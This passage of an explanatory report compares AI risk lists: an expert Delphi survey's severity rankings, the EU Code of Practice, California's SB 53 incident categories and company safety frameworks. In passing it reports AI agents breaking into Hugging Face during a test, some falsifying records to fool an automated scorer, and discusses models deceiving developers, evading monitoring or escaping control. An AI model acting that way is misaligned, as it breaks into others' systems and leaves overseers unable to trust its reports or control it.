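| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | A breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
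| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | A total surveillance state |

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
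| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The order within this table means very little. Three risks tie for first place, and the fifth is only 0.05 points behind. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but even the interval for false information overlaps all the others. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not whether such experts generally overestimate the danger.

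The study's best-known result is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference point and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. They did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and adding up the 24 figures would not give that probability.

### Where the everyday risks came

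Fraud, loss of privacy and lack of capability or robustness (the MIT heading closest to technical failure) all ranked outside the top five, and overreliance ranked 20th.

The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and overreliance came eighth. They could choose from the whole list, including subjects they had not rated. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may also have cared about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale had no column for loneliness or lost skills, so an expert worried about either would have had trouble expressing it as a severity rating.

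Weapons and cyberattacks led this second list, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* names fraud and scams as the top concern, at 27%, but the study ranks weapons and cyberattacks first.

A risk that ranks low overall can still be important to a particular organization. The experts judged finance and insurance highly vulnerable to fraud, and health care highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. A hospital that copied the overall ranking would therefore put some of its main risks near the bottom.

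### What mitigation changed

Average severity fell for every risk under pragmatic mitigations, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the highest-rated risks:

- dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to 12%;
- weapons and cyberattacks, from 21% to 12%;
- competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%;
- AI pursuing its own goals, by eight points to 9%.

Environmental harm fell less, from 17% to 12% according to PPC Land, so it moved up in the ranking to join the two leading risks. Power centralization fell from 18% to 11%, the same figure as for inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%.

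A risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 12%, so a larger drop for a race between developers than for environmental damage doesn't show that safeguards work better against the race. Saeri and colleagues also described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a strict international treaty while another pictured a few more audits. The study didn't assess which measures would work or what they would cost, and a moderate risk that is cheap to fix may deserve money before a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce.

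### How the scale and the categories affect the ranking

The levels of the scale are not equivalent across areas of harm. A breach of two million customers' records is "severe", and so is a disaster that kills half a million people. One expert, quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that 200 graphic designers who each lost a year's pay of $50,000 would take the damage past $1 million. That makes the harm "substantial", the same level as dozens of casualties. Two risks can therefore have the same average even if the experts were thinking of money for one and deaths for the other.

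The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after their pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

Another expert asked what the harm should be compared with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant, and some may die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, abandoning the formula might not save them. Experts who agreed on all the facts could still give different ratings if some counted every death and others counted only the deaths the alternative would have prevented.

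The probabilities are specialists' personal judgements, and specialists often give higher figures for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. People who agree to answer a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and 163 of the 826 people the researchers invited, directly or through colleagues, completed this one. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed 800 million people, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

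A category's rank also depends on where its boundaries lie. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes both governments that build autonomous weapons and lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools. Suppose the MIT scheme had split these into two categories, and each accounted for half of the 21% with no overlap. Each would then have a 10.5% chance of catastrophe, lower than any risk in the top five, even though the total risk would be the same.

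Merging categories has the opposite effect. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", and a category that combined them would rank first by chance of catastrophe. That chance would be between 21.5%, if one set of disasters contained the other, and 42.5%, if the two sets had none in common.

The same is true of the experts' top concerns. Of the experts, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality (the decline of a shared understanding of the facts). If these had been one category, between 22.1% and 43.7% would have chosen it, depending on how many had picked both, so it could have ranked well ahead of weapons or behind them.

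Averages can hide a risk. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive display of the results, lets readers replace the 24 subdomains with averages for their parent domains, which combines weapons, fraud and disinformation into a single figure. Someone setting priorities should therefore try a few reasonable ways of splitting and merging the categories, and be wary of any rank that changes each time.

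### What the EU attaches to its list

In law, a category's place on a list can matter more than its rank. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in the EU's sense of large-scale risks from the most capable models. Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks:

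- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** a model makes such attacks easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale or sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

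A provider that signs the Code must assess all four risks. It must also look for others, starting with risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, the concentration of power, and damage to privacy and public mental health. The provider then considers what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and whether the harm could spread widely, build up quickly or be hard to reverse.

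Under this second step, overreliance or privacy loss could count as a systemic risk. But the provider is the first to judge which risks count, and each one it identifies creates more work for it. A provider would have to justify leaving out cyberattacks, but if it left out emotional dependence, the regulator would have to argue that it should have been included.

### Which incidents companies must report

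Reporting duties are based on a different set of categories. A "serious incident" under the AI Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, providers of systemic-risk models report such incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, report to national authorities. Nobody is required to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. In May 2026, the EU agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to 2027.

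California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers the developers of the most capable models and requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
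4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

In California, a risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Delphi study used "catastrophic" only for far larger disasters, so a risk that fits one definition may not fit the other.

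New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both state laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers, and neither requires the reports to be made public. As of May 2026, they knew of no jurisdiction outside the EU and these two states that required companies to report AI incidents as such.

The next table applies the EU and Californian rules to familiar cases, assuming each involves a model covered by both. Regulators or courts might decide some of them differently.

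| Case | One of the EU Code's four risks? | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company loses millions to a cloned voice | No | Doubtful | No |
| A patient dies after following a chatbot's wrong advice | No | Yes, if the answer led to the death | No |
| A chatbot reveals a stranger's address | No | Possibly, as a breach of rights | No |
| AI agents break into another company during a test | Yes | Possibly | Probably not |
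| Publishers stop hiring junior writers | No | No | No |

The patient's death shows that a harm can require a report even if it is not on the list of specified risks. A provider that prepared only for the Code's four risks might have no system for noticing such a death.

The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to fit into the Californian categories. No one died or was injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category left is deception. Some of the agents falsified records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. The classification would then depend on whether fooling the scorer counts as evading the developer's monitoring, and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A reporting rule based on injuries will leave out some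 of the near misses that other companies could learn the most from.

### The companies' own lists

AI companies add their own categories in their safety frameworks. These lists come from versions published in 2025.

| Framework | Risks with thresholds | Also under study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy; models that copy themselves, hide their abilities or undermine safeguards |
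| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research | Cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that does AI research | Models that might reason their way around human control |

All three lack thresholds for fraud, privacy loss, overreliance and unemployment. The companies address some of these risks elsewhere, such as in their usage policies, but those policies usually don't make a model's release depend on a test result.

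Companies can rewrite these frameworks at any time. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Saeri and colleagues cite a report in *Time* that the company had dropped its main safety pledge. Anyone who relies on a framework should record its date and check for a newer version.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with methods already in use.

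The median score for identifying risks was only 16%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified, because their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company could test thoroughly for everything on its list and have no process for noticing a new kind of harm.

Listing a risk doesn't guarantee much either. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Several judge the risk from their own models relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others could lower theirs without breaking any promise.

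These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company that is careful in practice may score low because its framework is vague, and another may score high for a detailed framework that nobody reads. The benchmark comes from earlier work by members of the same team. They had to use their judgement in scoring, but they published their reasons for all 780 scores.

The wording of a framework can have legal consequences. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise little, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a commitment to "consider" pausing development "as appropriate".

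### Manipulation on and off the lists

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU have treated manipulation differently. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. When the company assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it rated persuasion "medium" and the other three categories "low".

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Its revised framework tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A propaganda campaign usually takes time, and people can sometimes correct the false beliefs it spreads. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by investigating misuse and through its usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning.

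Three months later, the EU included harmful manipulation among its four specified risks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though it doesn't track that risk under its April 2025 framework.

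OpenAI has a reasonable point about measurement, since a company can't stop at a threshold that nobody knows how to test. But usage rules operate mostly after release, when propagandists already have access to the model and investigators have to find them among millions of users. A test before release can at least show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. If the tests are poor, that is a reason to improve them. Meanwhile, a company could keep manipulation under study, as OpenAI does with several other risks.

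The Delphi study can't show whether manipulation belongs on a short list, because the MIT scheme splits it across four categories. The scheme puts political manipulation under disinformation and influence, manipulation for personal gain under fraud, a model's ability to manipulate under dangerous capabilities, and a model's manipulation of people for its own ends under AI pursuing its own goals. Experts who worried about manipulation could have chosen any of the four, so manipulation has no rank of its own.

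The EU and Google DeepMind both list manipulation as a risk, but they define it narrowly. The EU's definition concerns large populations and important decision-makers, and Google DeepMind's concerns severe harm. A chatbot that persuades one lonely pensioner to give away his savings would probably fall under neither.

### Short lists and harms without an owner

The best argument for a short list is that some decisions can't wait for evidence of harm. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, its developer has to find out before release. That takes specialist tests, strong security and managers willing to delay a profitable product. A company that had to run this process for 24 risks might do it badly for all of them. Developers are also in an unusually good position to prevent these harms, because a change to the model affects every user at once, while safeguards that customers add may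 come too late.

Short lists are also easier to enforce, because an outsider can check whether a company tested for four named risks much more easily than whether it gave "appropriate attention" to everything that might go wrong.

Critics can reply that a risk gets onto the list partly because it is easy to test for. The Delphi study supports them. Environmental harm, inequality and power centralization were three of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with mitigations, yet none has a threshold in the three company frameworks or a place among the EU's four specified risks. Testing models would do little about these risks anyway. Reducing them requires competition law, employment policy or limits on energy use, so someone other than a developer's safety team has to take responsibility for them.

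The people who suffer most harm from AI have little power to prevent it. The experts rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. They assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares this to aviation and medicine, where the public is also exposed to other people's mistakes. Those industries have binding standards, liability and enforcement, which are new or missing for AI.

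One expert objected to putting so much responsibility on developers, comparing general-purpose AI to a knife. If manufacturers had to answer for every stabbing, the expert argued, they would make blunt knives, and criminals would use clubs. This objection is fair for fraud, where someone other than the developer intends the harm, but less convincing for overreliance, because the developer decides how confident the chatbot sounds.

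When everyone shares responsibility, several layers of protection can catch one another's failures, but Saeri and colleagues warn that a duty shared by many may end up belonging to nobody. In the case of the man with chest pains, the developer could point to its warning, the company that offered the chatbot could point to the developer, and the health regulator could say that a general chatbot is not a medical device.

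Police already investigate fraud, and Europe has data protection authorities for privacy, so the claim that nobody is responsible for common harms is too broad. Leaving fraud and privacy violations off a list of catastrophic risks does little damage if these bodies have the money and skills to deal with AI. The omission is more serious for emotional dependence, lost skills and the disappearance of entry-level jobs, which may break no law and produce no single event to report.

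A government could keep a short list of categories for decisions about whether to release a model, and a longer list that names a responsible body for every other category. Fraud might go to the police and leaked records to the data protection authority. If the government can't name a body for emotional dependence, it has found a harm that nobody is responsible for, whatever its rank.
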